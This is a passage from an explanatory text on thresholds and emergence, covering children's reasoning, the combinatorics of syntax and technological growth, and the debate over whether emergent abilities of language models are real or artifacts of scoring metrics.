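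The test format also matters. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) compared statistical models on two data sets. For 779 children who took a paper test, a model with distinct rules fitted best. For 808 children who played an online version with a time limit, rewards and immediate feedback, the best model combined distinct groups of children with a gradual effect of how much the two sides of the scale differed. Time pressure may lead children to rely on a quick impression, while a paper test gives them time to apply a rule. The two groups also differed in age and practice, so the comparison can't show which feature of the test mattered.

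Of the three changes, the one in reasoning looks most like a real transition, at least for some children. Conservation provides better evidence for it than the balance scale, because researchers followed the same children for months and many of them moved from a consistent mistake to consistent success between two sessions. A fast but gradual change could still happen in the three weeks between sessions, so daily tests around the switch would be more convincing. It is plausible that children need a critical mass of words before they develop grammar, but the link between vocabulary and grammar doesn't establish this. Most children's vocabulary records show no clear sign of a spurt, and word learning would accelerate even without one.

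## Combinatorial growth in language and technology

To describe any of ten objects doing any of ten actions, such as "lion sleeps" or "monkey runs", a group needs either 100 separate signals or 20 words that combine. For 100 objects and 100 actions, it needs either 10,000 signals or 200 words. The number of possible messages grows much faster than the number of words, so a modest increase in vocabulary can greatly expand what people can say.

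Researchers have used this arithmetic to explain why humans have grammar, and why technology changed slowly for most of prehistory and then very fast.

### When syntax pays

To combine words, people have to learn how the words in a sentence relate to each other. Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen (2000) concluded in *The evolution of syntactic communication* that the benefit of syntax outweighs this extra learning, and natural selection favours it, only once the number of events worth talking about passes a threshold. Plotkin and Nowak (2001) explain the mathematics in *Major Transitions in Language Evolution*.

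In the model, words spread like infections. People are born knowing none and pick them up from others. Each word has a reproductive ratio R, which is the average number of people who would learn it from one person if nobody else knew it:

R = b × q × φ

Here b is the number of chances to learn a word in a lifetime, q is the probability of remembering a word after one such chance, and φ is the word's share of everything people say. If R is 1 or less, the word dies out. If R is more than 1, the share of people who know the word settles at 1 − 1/R. This share has a kink at R = 1, like the one in a random network at one link per node.

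Suppose the 100 events are equally common, and people have 2,000 chances to learn and remember one time in ten. A signal for a single event then has an R of 2, so half the population knows it, and two people picked at random both know it only 25 percent of the time. With syntax, each noun appears in a tenth of all sentences. In the model, each chance teaches the noun or the verb but not both, so R is 10. If words in sentences are as easy to remember as separate signals, two people picked at random both know the noun and verb for an event 73 percent of the time.

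When people know most of the words, and there are n objects and n actions, syntax works better if

n × p > 3q/q_s

where p is the share of object–action pairs that actually occur and q_s is the probability of remembering a word from a sentence. The left side is the average number of events in which each word is useful. If q and q_s are equal, that number has to exceed three.

Ten objects and ten actions easily pass this test if every object can perform every action. But if each object has only its own action, so that lions only sleep and monkeys only run, there are just ten events, and ten signals are easier to learn than 20 words. The threshold therefore depends on how the events are structured as well as how many there are. It is nine events if all the object-action pairs occur and 90 if only a tenth of them do.

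People's success at communicating changes smoothly through this threshold. The only abrupt change is in which system works better, as with Napoleon's cavalry. Over many generations, natural selection could turn a slight advantage into a complete change of system. However, the calculation compares a population where everyone uses syntax with one where nobody does, so it doesn't explain how the first person to use a sentence would benefit if nobody else understood it.

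Plotkin and Nowak use a related argument to explain why words are made of smaller sounds. If every concept had its own sound, new sounds would increasingly resemble old ones, and confusion would limit how much people could communicate. Sequences of sounds avoid this limit. Forty distinct sounds can form 64,000 sequences of three, so a language can leave out the ones that are easy to confuse. There is no threshold in this case, and the possible benefit grows exponentially with word length.

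### Do animals fit the model?

Scott-Phillips and Blythe (2013), in *Why is combinatorial communication rare in the natural world*, object that the syntax threshold doesn't match what animals do. Apes and monkeys have many more gestures than the threshold requires but don't combine them, while putty-nosed monkeys combine signals despite having fewer than the threshold. They call "pyow" for leopards and "hack" for eagles, and a pyow followed by a hack seems to signal that the group is about to move.

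Neither example settles the question. An animal could have many gestures but few messages with parts worth reusing. The putty-nosed monkeys' combination of two calls isn't syntax in the model's sense, because its meaning doesn't come from the meanings of those calls.

Scott-Phillips and Blythe suggest a different obstacle to combining signals. A signal and the response to it are each useless without the other, so new signals have to develop from behaviour that already exists for another reason. For example, animals probably first urinated at the edge of familiar territory out of fear, and others then used the smell to tell where the territory ended. Such starting points are rare for combined signals. People can get around this because they recognise when someone is trying to tell them something, and can guess what a new combination means. On this view, understanding other people's intentions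 mattered more than having many things to say.

Some recent studies have reported more complex combinations in animals, but the evidence is disputed. In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) argued that wild bonobos use one call to modify the meaning of another. In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) applied the same analysis to random data and got statistically significant results in 34.5 to 84.3 percent of simulations, depending on how they treated missing data. The rate should have been about 5 percent. With a stricter test, the bonobos' calls showed no more structure than chance could easily produce.

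In a well-known combination, Japanese great tits give an alert call followed by a call that summons other birds. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* describes a simpler explanation for this: the calls may be two separate messages. A bird that hears both from the same neighbour has good reason to come and mob a predator, even if it doesn't understand them as a single phrase.

Crockford, Wittig and Girard‐Buttoz (2026), in *Utterance evolution*, conclude that most species use only a few combinations, usually of two calls, and that only humans are known to combine meanings freely. They suspect that some of these apparent limits reflect a lack of research. To test the syntax threshold, biologists would need to know how many relevant events each call could help describe, but they are still working out what many single calls mean.

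### Inventions that build on inventions

People can also combine tools, for example by tying a stone blade to a bone handle. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, give rough figures for how many kinds of tools people have had. There were perhaps a dozen 2.6 million years ago, several hundred between 50,000 and 15,000 years ago, thousands in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago, and billions today.

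The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. The Space Shuttle, for instance, wasn't possible until someone had developed rockets. Roger Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues turned the idea into an equation in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018). Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study this version, named after the theory of the adjacent possible:

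M(t + 1) = M(t) × (1 − μ) + Σ α_i × C(M(t), i)

M is the number of items, μ is the share of them lost at each step, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M. The sum runs over all combinations of two or more items, and α_i is the fraction of combinations of size i that produce something new at each step.

M items can form 2^M − M − 1 combinations of two or more. Three items have 4 combinations, ten have 1,013 and twenty have more than a million. If every combination worked and became a new item, and no items disappeared, a stock of two items would grow to 3, 7, 127 and then about 10^38.

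If only one combination in 10,000 works at each step, the same stock takes 7,800 steps to pass ten billion. It takes about two thirds of those steps to grow from two items to three, and another fifth to grow from three to four. Almost all the growth happens in the remaining steps, so a graph shows a long plateau and then a nearly vertical rise. Making larger combinations less likely to succeed lengthens the plateau but doesn't prevent the rise.

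A simpler equation shows that there need not be a threshold at the end of the plateau. Suppose only pairs can combine. M items form about M²/2 pairs, and if each pair produces new items at a rate a, then

dM/dt = aM²/2

With a = 0.01 and ten initial items, M reaches 20 at t = 10, 40 at t = 15 and 100 at t = 18. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so M becomes infinite at t = 20. No real stock of items can become infinite, and Steel and colleagues interpret such results as a sudden rise to a very large but finite number.

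The curve has no special point before t = 20. It reaches half the height of the graph at t = 16 if the vertical axis goes up to 100, and at t = 19.96 if the axis goes up to 10,000. The plateau seems to end later on the second graph only because the scale is different.

Ordinary exponential growth can also look like a plateau followed by a steep rise, but its doubling time is constant, while the doubling time in the combinatorial models keeps shrinking. Cortês and colleagues say the equation might apply to income per person, manufactured goods and US patents. A graph of this shape is weak evidence that combination drives the growth in any of these unless the doubling time also shrinks. Even then, other kinds of feedback could be responsible.

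### Can anyone see the rise coming?

Cortês and colleagues argue that it is essentially impossible to predict when the rise will start until it is under way. In one of their examples, each item produces modified versions of itself at a rate of 1 percent per step, while each combination has only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a new item. The stock grows almost exactly exponentially until it reaches about 17 items, at around step 210. Combinations then become the main source of new items and growth explodes, with almost no sign of this in the earlier part of the curve.

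Someone who knew both rates could still calculate the timing. In a random version of the model, Steel and colleagues found that a stock of ten items took an average of 242 units of time to explode, with a standard deviation of only 12. But a researcher can learn little about combinations from the curve while they are still rare, and would have to measure directly how often they succeed.

Cortês and colleagues suggest that, if the equation describes economic growth and its effects on the environment, humanity could be in danger within decades. That is a large extrapolation from a model with no limits on resources. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions related work in which the ageing of inventions prevents an explosion in some cases.

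### How loss creates a threshold

People also abandon tools and forget skills. Suppose each item in the simplified example disappears at a rate of 0.1. The equation becomes

dM/dt = 0.005M² − 0.1M

At M = 20, gains and losses are both 2 per unit of time, so a stock of exactly 20 stays the same. A stock of 21 explodes after about 30 units of time, while a stock of 19 falls to 10 in about 29 units and to 1 in about 59. The ten items that exploded at t = 20 in the earlier example now die out.

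This is a true threshold, because the eventual outcome jumps from nothing to unlimited growth as the starting stock passes 20. A stock of 20 is like a ball on the ridge between two valleys in the model of children's reasoning, where a slight push decides which valley it ends up in.

A loss rate just below the threshold delays the explosion surprisingly little. Cortês and colleagues calculated that for a stock of two items, with one combination in a hundred succeeding, the critical loss rate is 0.005 per step. With no loss, the stock explodes after 85 steps. It takes 327 steps at a loss rate of 0.0049 and 686 at 0.004999.

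Real gains and losses are partly random. Steel and colleagues proved that in their random model, the stock always eventually explodes or dies out rather than settling at a stable size. Chance also makes the threshold less sharp. In the simplified example, if items are gained and lost one at a time at the same average rates, the chance of an explosion is about 0.5 percent starting from 10 items, 47 percent from 20 and 98 percent from 30.

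If pairs were a tenth as productive, the threshold would be at about 200 items instead of 20, and the blurred range would be about a third as wide relative to the threshold. The threshold gets sharper as the system grows, as a real transition should.

### Copying accuracy and population size

In the simplified example, the threshold is 2μ/a, where μ is the loss rate. A stock of 15 items therefore dies out if the loss rate is 0.08 but explodes if it is 0.07. When knowledge passes from person to person, copying mistakes are one source of loss, so slightly more accurate copying could decide whether a culture grows.

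In 2012, Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland used a simulation to argue that accurate copying is the key to cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones learned. Small improvements in accuracy were enough to let culture accumulate. They also found that progress depended more on combining existing traits than on inventing entirely new ones.

A rough calculation shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose each skilled person teaches two pupils, who learn a skill only if they copy every step correctly. The skill can last only if, on average, more than one of the two pupils succeeds. If pupils copy each step correctly 90 percent of the time, a lasting skill can have at most six steps. At 99 percent, it can have 68. Each skill has a threshold of accuracy below which it dies out, but the length of the longest skill that can survive rises smoothly with accuracy.

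*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a simulation in which brain size and learning from others evolve together. When most individuals already learned from others at the start, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions if copying accuracy was above 85 percent. When most started out learning alone, accuracy had to be nearly 100 percent. Social learning was hard to evolve in the model by design, so these exact figures shouldn't be applied to our ancestors. The effect of the starting point is more informative, because it means that learning from others can be hard to begin but easy to maintain.

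The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the size of a population can also be critical. In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger population produces more of these. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far the most common copy falls short, β measures how much copies vary and N is the number of people. If α is five times β, the skill improves only in a population of more than about 83. If it is seven times β, the population has to exceed about 616. The rate of improvement changes smoothly with population size, but whether the skill improves or declines over time depends on which side of the critical size the population is.

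Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians had simpler tools than people on the Australian mainland after rising seas had isolated the island. Read objected that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment than on population size. The model's result depends on everyone copying the most skilled person. If people copied their own parents instead, average skill would change at the same rate in a population of any size.

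Laboratory experiments support the general direction of both theories. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews studies in which successive participants improved things such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. Improvements were more likely to accumulate when people could use teaching or language, and in larger or partly connected groups. But these results are as consistent with a gradual effect as with a threshold. Finding a critical value would require testing many levels of accuracy or many group sizes.

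Accurate copying may also be less essential than it is in the models. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* describes simulated travellers whose routes, like those of pigeons, improved over generations without sophisticated communication. This shows that a culture can improve one solution without much copying ability, though not that it can keep combining solutions into new ones. People may also copy accurately without imitating actions. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* reports that children can copy a design without seeing how anyone made it.

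### The cost of searching

In the adjacent-possible equation, each new combination is another opportunity. In *The Human Evolutionary Transition* (2023), Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind emphasise that combinatorial growth also creates a problem, because possible sequences of actions multiply so fast that searching through them takes a great deal of time and effort.

With ten possible actions, there are 100,000 sequences of five actions and 10 billion sequences of ten. An animal that tried one sequence a minute without resting would need 69 days to try all the five-action sequences and about 19,000 years to try all the ten-action ones. A bigger memory would let the animal learn longer sequences, but the animal would also have many more useless ones to try. Extra capacity, including the memory needed for recursion, might therefore not help unless something narrowed the search.

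Feedback can greatly narrow the search for a useful sequence of actions. If the animal can tell after each action whether it chose correctly, it needs at most 100 attempts to find a sequence of ten, because it has ten options at each of ten steps. Copying someone who already knows the sequence can remove most of the remaining search. Accurate copying could therefore make a larger memory worthwhile, as well as prevent the loss of skills.

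Limits on testing can also remove the threshold from the growth model. In the equation with loss, four times as many pairs lead to four times as many discoveries. But suppose people can test only a fixed number of combinations per unit of time, and find two useful ones in that time however many items they have. With the same loss rate of 0.1, the stock still balances at 20 items, but now it moves towards 20 from either side instead of away from it. Explosive growth requires people to test more combinations, or get better at choosing which to test, as the number of combinations grows. Cortês and colleagues raise the possibility that a shortage of inventors limits growth, but leave it for future work.

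In *Recursive Combination Has Adaptability in Diversifiability of Production and Material Culture*, Toya and Hashimoto (2018) used a simulation to study when the benefits of a more powerful way of combining things outweigh its drawbacks. Simulated toolmakers could either add parts one at a time or make a sub-assembly, store it, and later join it to something else. Someone making a spear, for example, could put adhesive on the shaft before attaching the head. They call this recursive combination because the result of one combination becomes a part in another.

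Sub-assemblies gave the toolmakers more than one way to make a product, which helped when one method failed, and let different products share parts of the same process. The ability to make sub-assemblies was more likely to evolve when toolmakers had more time to make things and each manipulation carried a smaller penalty. Toya and Hashimoto suggest that our ancestors needed more opportunities to make tools, and had to find them easier to handle, before recursive combination could evolve.

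## Abilities that appear as language models grow, and the choice of measure

Language models come in families that share a design and differ mainly in size. The largest GPT-3 model has 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest, and researchers can give both the same questions. This makes the effects of size much easier to study than those of a child's growing memory or vocabulary. In 2022, researchers reported that scores on many tasks stayed near chance across most of the available sizes and then rose steeply. A year later, another group argued that much of the steepness came from the scoring rules.

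### What researchers found in 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected results from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. In most tests, the prompt contained a few worked examples followed by a new question, and the model had no further training. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if scores were near chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it.

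| Task | Model family | Largest size near chance (parameters) | Next size tested, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Chinchilla | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion |

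Every version of GPT-3 had failed the last task. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. PaLM succeeded without that change, but it was trained with about eight times as much computation as the largest GPT-3.

Many of the other examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 of them by how performance changed as models grew. They judged 67 to be emergent and 58 to improve smoothly, while on 45 no model beat chance. On most of the other 40, models beat chance but larger models did no better than smaller ones. The team found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. A relatively low share of arithmetic tasks were emergent, although arithmetic is the best-known example.

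Some techniques also worked only in large models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering maths problems helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

Factors other than size also mattered. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models, trained with more computation, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data or a better design.

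The tested sizes in the table are also far apart. Nobody tested a Gopher model between 7 and 280 billion parameters, so its score could have climbed gradually over that fortyfold range and still looked like a jump. Widely spaced readings of a cooling magnet can also make a gradual change look sudden.

### The same kinds of task in 2026

Current models rarely fail at simple arithmetic or word puzzles. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people, including sums, sorting lists and rearranging letters. They had kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, but the 18 models still averaged 98 percent on the mathematical and symbolic ones.

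The 45 tasks that no model could do in 2022 included mathematical induction and programming in Python. Kelly and colleagues note that AI has since reached gold-medal level at the finals of the ICPC, a leading university programming contest, and contributed to computer-checked proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

Larger size explains only part of this progress. Today's models usually reason in writing before they answer, which helps even on easy questions. When Kelly and colleagues switched off this reasoning in one small model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, its score on their strictest measure fell from 45 to 8 percent.

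### How smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simple explanation for the steep curves. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the right answer has L tokens, and the model gets each of them right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, its expected score is about

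p^L

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Average number of wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

A large improvement in per-token accuracy, from 0.5 to 0.8, barely lifts a model's exact-match score on 20-token answers above zero. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the score from 12 to 82 percent. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. Exact match therefore produces a steep but smooth curve.

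Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters. The probability p of getting a token right is exp(−loss), so the exact-match score for an answer of L tokens is exp(−L × loss).

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit this well. Krakauer and colleagues report 1 percent for the model with about 6 billion parameters, 8 percent for 13 billion and 80 percent for 175 billion. The loss over the whole answer is minus the natural logarithm of the score, which gives 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. A power law fitted to the losses of the two smaller models, using 6.7 billion as the exact size of the first, predicts a score of 79 percent for the largest. Because the scores are rounded, the prediction could range from about 68 to 88 percent. Three points can't establish a law, but someone with this formula could have forecast the jump using only the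 two smaller models, which nearly always failed.

Small tests make the curve look even sharper. A model with a 0.8 probability of getting each token right gets about 1 percent of 20-token answers right, so on a test of 50 questions it will score zero more than half the time and appear to lack the ability completely.

### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues asked four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. They first scored the results by exact match, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer. For answers of four or five digits, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, remove or change to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with size.

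On a larger test, even the small models got some answers exactly right, and their accuracy fell with answer length L roughly as p^L.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" surveyed BIG-bench to see whether jumps occurred with particular tasks or scoring rules. It used BIG-bench's "emergence score", which divides the total change in a model family's results by the typical change from one model size to the next. Results of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 score 4, while 1, 2, 1, 2 and 50 score 49. At most five of the 39 scoring rules mainly used in BIG-bench tasks showed possible emergence.

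Two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Multiple-choice grading gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use these two rules, because common rules would account for many of the cases anyway.

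In a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's existing answers to multiple-choice tasks on which its results had jumped. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, a continuous metric based on the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answers.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. Some networks learned to compress small photographs and reconstruct them. Their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a strict cutoff stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Others learned to recognise handwritten characters. Their accuracy on single characters rose smoothly, but seemed to jump when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters right together. These experiments show that a scoring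 rule can create a jump, but they don't show that it created any particular jump in a language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues won an outstanding paper award for this work at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Schaeffer said that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper concludes more cautiously that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and it leaves open whether language models also have real emergent abilities.

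### When only a fully correct answer will do

One reply is that people often need answers that are exactly correct. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. A model that gets 1 percent of such answers right is useless for most purposes, while one that gets 82 percent right may be worth having. The gain in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

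But the length of the answer determines where this gain occurs. The exact-match score reaches 50 percent at p = 0.87 for a 5-token answer, 0.966 for 20 tokens and 0.993 for 100. The change looks abrupt because of what we count as success, as with Napoleon's cavalry, and the model need not have a threshold at any of these points.

Humanity's First Exam shows how much a stricter standard can change the results of current models. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group test the same skill and differ only in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each question from every model and used them to calculate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

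The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of questions right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when all 16 answers had to be right. The table compares four models' results with p^16, the score we would expect if errors were independent.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right, if errors were independent | All 16 right, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
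| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29 points behind on the stricter measure. If one correct answer out of 16 were enough, all four models would score 98 percent or more. All of these scores come from the same answers, combined by different rules.

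The actual scores are much higher than p^16 because errors are not independent. A model that fails a question once often fails it again. On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in neighbouring tokens are not independent either, so the p^L formula can be far off for a particular task, although it explains why exact match rises steeply.

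The stricter measure also lacks a human benchmark. People answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. But each person answered each question only once and didn't see the variants, so nobody knows how often people would get all 16 right.

### What partial credit can miss

Another reply is that smooth scores can fail to reflect the structure of a task. For example, the sum of 4,217 and 3,568 is 7,785. The answers 7,786 and 2,785 each have one wrong digit, so they get the same score if we count wrong digits, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000.

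A model can also earn partial credit before it can add. It might learn that the answer probably has four digits, or work out the last digit from 7 + 8, without being able to carry the 1. Its partial-credit score could rise smoothly as it learns several such skills, even if the ability to carry appears abruptly.

The early researchers had considered partial credit. The BIG-bench team noticed that accuracy could jump while the loss improved smoothly. Wei and colleagues then examined six emergent tasks and found that the loss on the right answers improved even among models whose accuracy was still near chance. But on the three tasks that required written answers, the loss began improving at a different rate at about the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply. Scores that gave partial credit for similar wording also rose abruptly. Wei and colleagues added that many emergent tasks are multiple-choice,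 so long answers can't be the whole explanation.

The score on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2 percent and a wrong one 3 percent, and the rest goes to words that are not among the options. A larger model has learned to choose from the list and gives the same two options 20 and 30 percent. Its loss on the right option is 1.6, down from the small model's 3.9, but it still picks the wrong one. Wei and colleagues saw something similar in three tasks. The loss fell for right and wrong options together, and accuracy rose only at the scale where the two losses began to separate.

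This helps to explain why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. Even if the trend for the right option is smooth, one also has to know what will happen to the others. In a 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and other colleagues ranked several measures by how closely they follow scale. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) cites one of their results, that the probability of the right option relative to the other options was more closely related to training compute than the Brier score was.

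In some cases, the threshold lies in the network itself, and no choice of measure can remove it. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. That minimum depends on the task's difficulty, much as the counter can handle deeper nesting with each extra bit. Particular tasks can therefore become possible at particular sizes even if language models have no general threshold.

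### Thresholds in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that the jumps remained on some benchmarks even under continuous metrics, which suggests that scoring rules do not cause all of them.

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had almost the same scores, whether they had reached it through more parameters or more training text. Loss was therefore a better control variable than size or compute.

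Scores on eight benchmarks improved steadily from the start, but scores on the other four stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, equivalent to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 11 percent. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems. The threshold was about the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The question format doesn't seem to explain the threshold, because scores on a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's improved from the start.

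Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability the model gave the correct option and the Brier score. Performance still rose above chance only when the loss fell below the threshold.

They also questioned whether a smoothly improving Brier score always means that a model is learning the task. Suppose that on questions with four options, one model always puts all its probability on option A, and another always gives each option 25 percent. If the right answers are spread evenly over the options, the first model averages a Brier score of 1.5 and the second 0.75, where lower is better. The second score is half the first, but neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

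Du and colleagues suspect that this happened when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown. That would restore the threshold, but the estimate depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the Brier score.

The curves that Du and colleagues describe have a kink. Scores start at chance and climb gradually, without a jump, once the loss passes the threshold. This is good evidence that scoring rules don't explain every case, but it covers only the exam questions. The researchers scored the maths problems by exact match alone, so a steep curve of the p^L kind could still explain the flat stretch there. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to their training text and how they split it into tokens.

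Smaller experiments have found similar results. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tested whether small transformers could recall a sequence from earlier in their input. Larger models learned to do this from fewer training examples, but models of most sizes learned it at about the same loss.

Loss itself can drop suddenly during training, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that results from different random seeds can be bimodal even under a continuous metric.

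### Opposite trends that cancel out

An average score can stay flat while performance on some questions changes. Wu and Lo compared 56 language models and divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the smaller models did on them. They used a continuous metric based on the probability of the right option relative to the others.

As models grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again. For models below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled, so the average score stayed flat. The average began to rise steeply at about the point where scores on the easiest questions began their second rise.

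One of the hard questions is which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right option is "cold to hot without external energy", but small models gave it an average probability of only 18 percent. They gave 29 percent to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't" in the question. Wu and Lo suggest that as models grow, they first get better at answering the question as if it had no negation, which lowers their scores. Only larger models take the negation into account.

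For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to a known pattern in which larger networks first fit accidental details of their training data too closely, then improve again at still larger sizes. But they count questions as "easy" if small models did well on them, and some of that success may be luck. One question is roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The small models favoured 90 percent, although few people would call this an easy fact. If some early successes came from lucky preferences like this, scores could fall when larger models lose those preferences and rise again when they learn the facts.

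Wu and Lo also found that the effect of the metric depends on the task. With their continuous metric, the curve for a set of questions in Persian became smooth, but the curves for MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply.

They then forecast the rise by fitting one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the threshold, and averaging the two. This predicted the later scores better than fitting a single S-curve to overall accuracy. However, they had located the threshold from the full graph, including the larger models. A forecaster working before those models existed would not have known which side of the threshold the latest model was on.

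### Steep curves and new structures

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "emergent". Wei and colleagues' basic definition requires only that larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack, while Schaeffer and colleagues question whether the ability appears sharply and unpredictably.

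Krakauer and colleagues reject both standards, because they use "emergence" only for a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description, however gradually it forms.

They list five conditions and say that at least some of them should hold:

- Adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation.
- A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces one.
- The system forms compressed representations and uses them.
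- It finds a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities.
- It can use what it learned from one task to solve others.

Language models are a difficult case because they learn from a huge amount of text written by people, which may already contain much of what a model appears to discover. Water molecules, by contrast, form a crystal by following simple rules, without being given a plan. The influence of the training text is one reason why Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network as well as test scores.

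One possible example from Krakauer and colleagues involves no change of scale. Researchers trained a transformer only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Inside the network, they found a representation of the board, which the training data never showed directly. If the network uses this representation to choose legal moves, its behavior can be described much more simply than by listing all its parameters. But a later study suggested that the representation might be a large collection of special-case rules, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network relies on it.

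This standard distinguishes a network that has reorganised from one that has only reached a certain score on a test. It is less useful for predicting what the next model will be able to do, since a useful or dangerous ability can appear whether or not it has a simple internal description. It is also hard to apply to large models, because researchers only partly understand their internal workings. Small transformers trained on artificial tasks are easier to study, because researchers know the rules behind the training data and can track whether a structure forms in the network as its performance improves.

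## Percolation in a transformer trained on an artificial language

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on sentences from a language they had invented. They knew all its rules, so they could test when the model learned each one and compare the timing with a prediction from percolation theory.

### The language and the tasks

A set of grammar rules first produces a random string of parts of speech for each sentence. A program then fills in words that suit each other. In English, for example, "tall" and "walk" both suit a man, but "walk" doesn't suit a telephone. The invented language has 900 entities (its nouns) and 18,000 properties, divided equally into 10 classes, so each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. Any property in a class suits any entity in it, but the training sentences pair each entity with only a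 random 15 percent of those properties, or 270.

Descriptive sentences give an entity a property, as in "the man is tall". Relative sentences join a subject and an object with a verb, as in "the man walked to the library".

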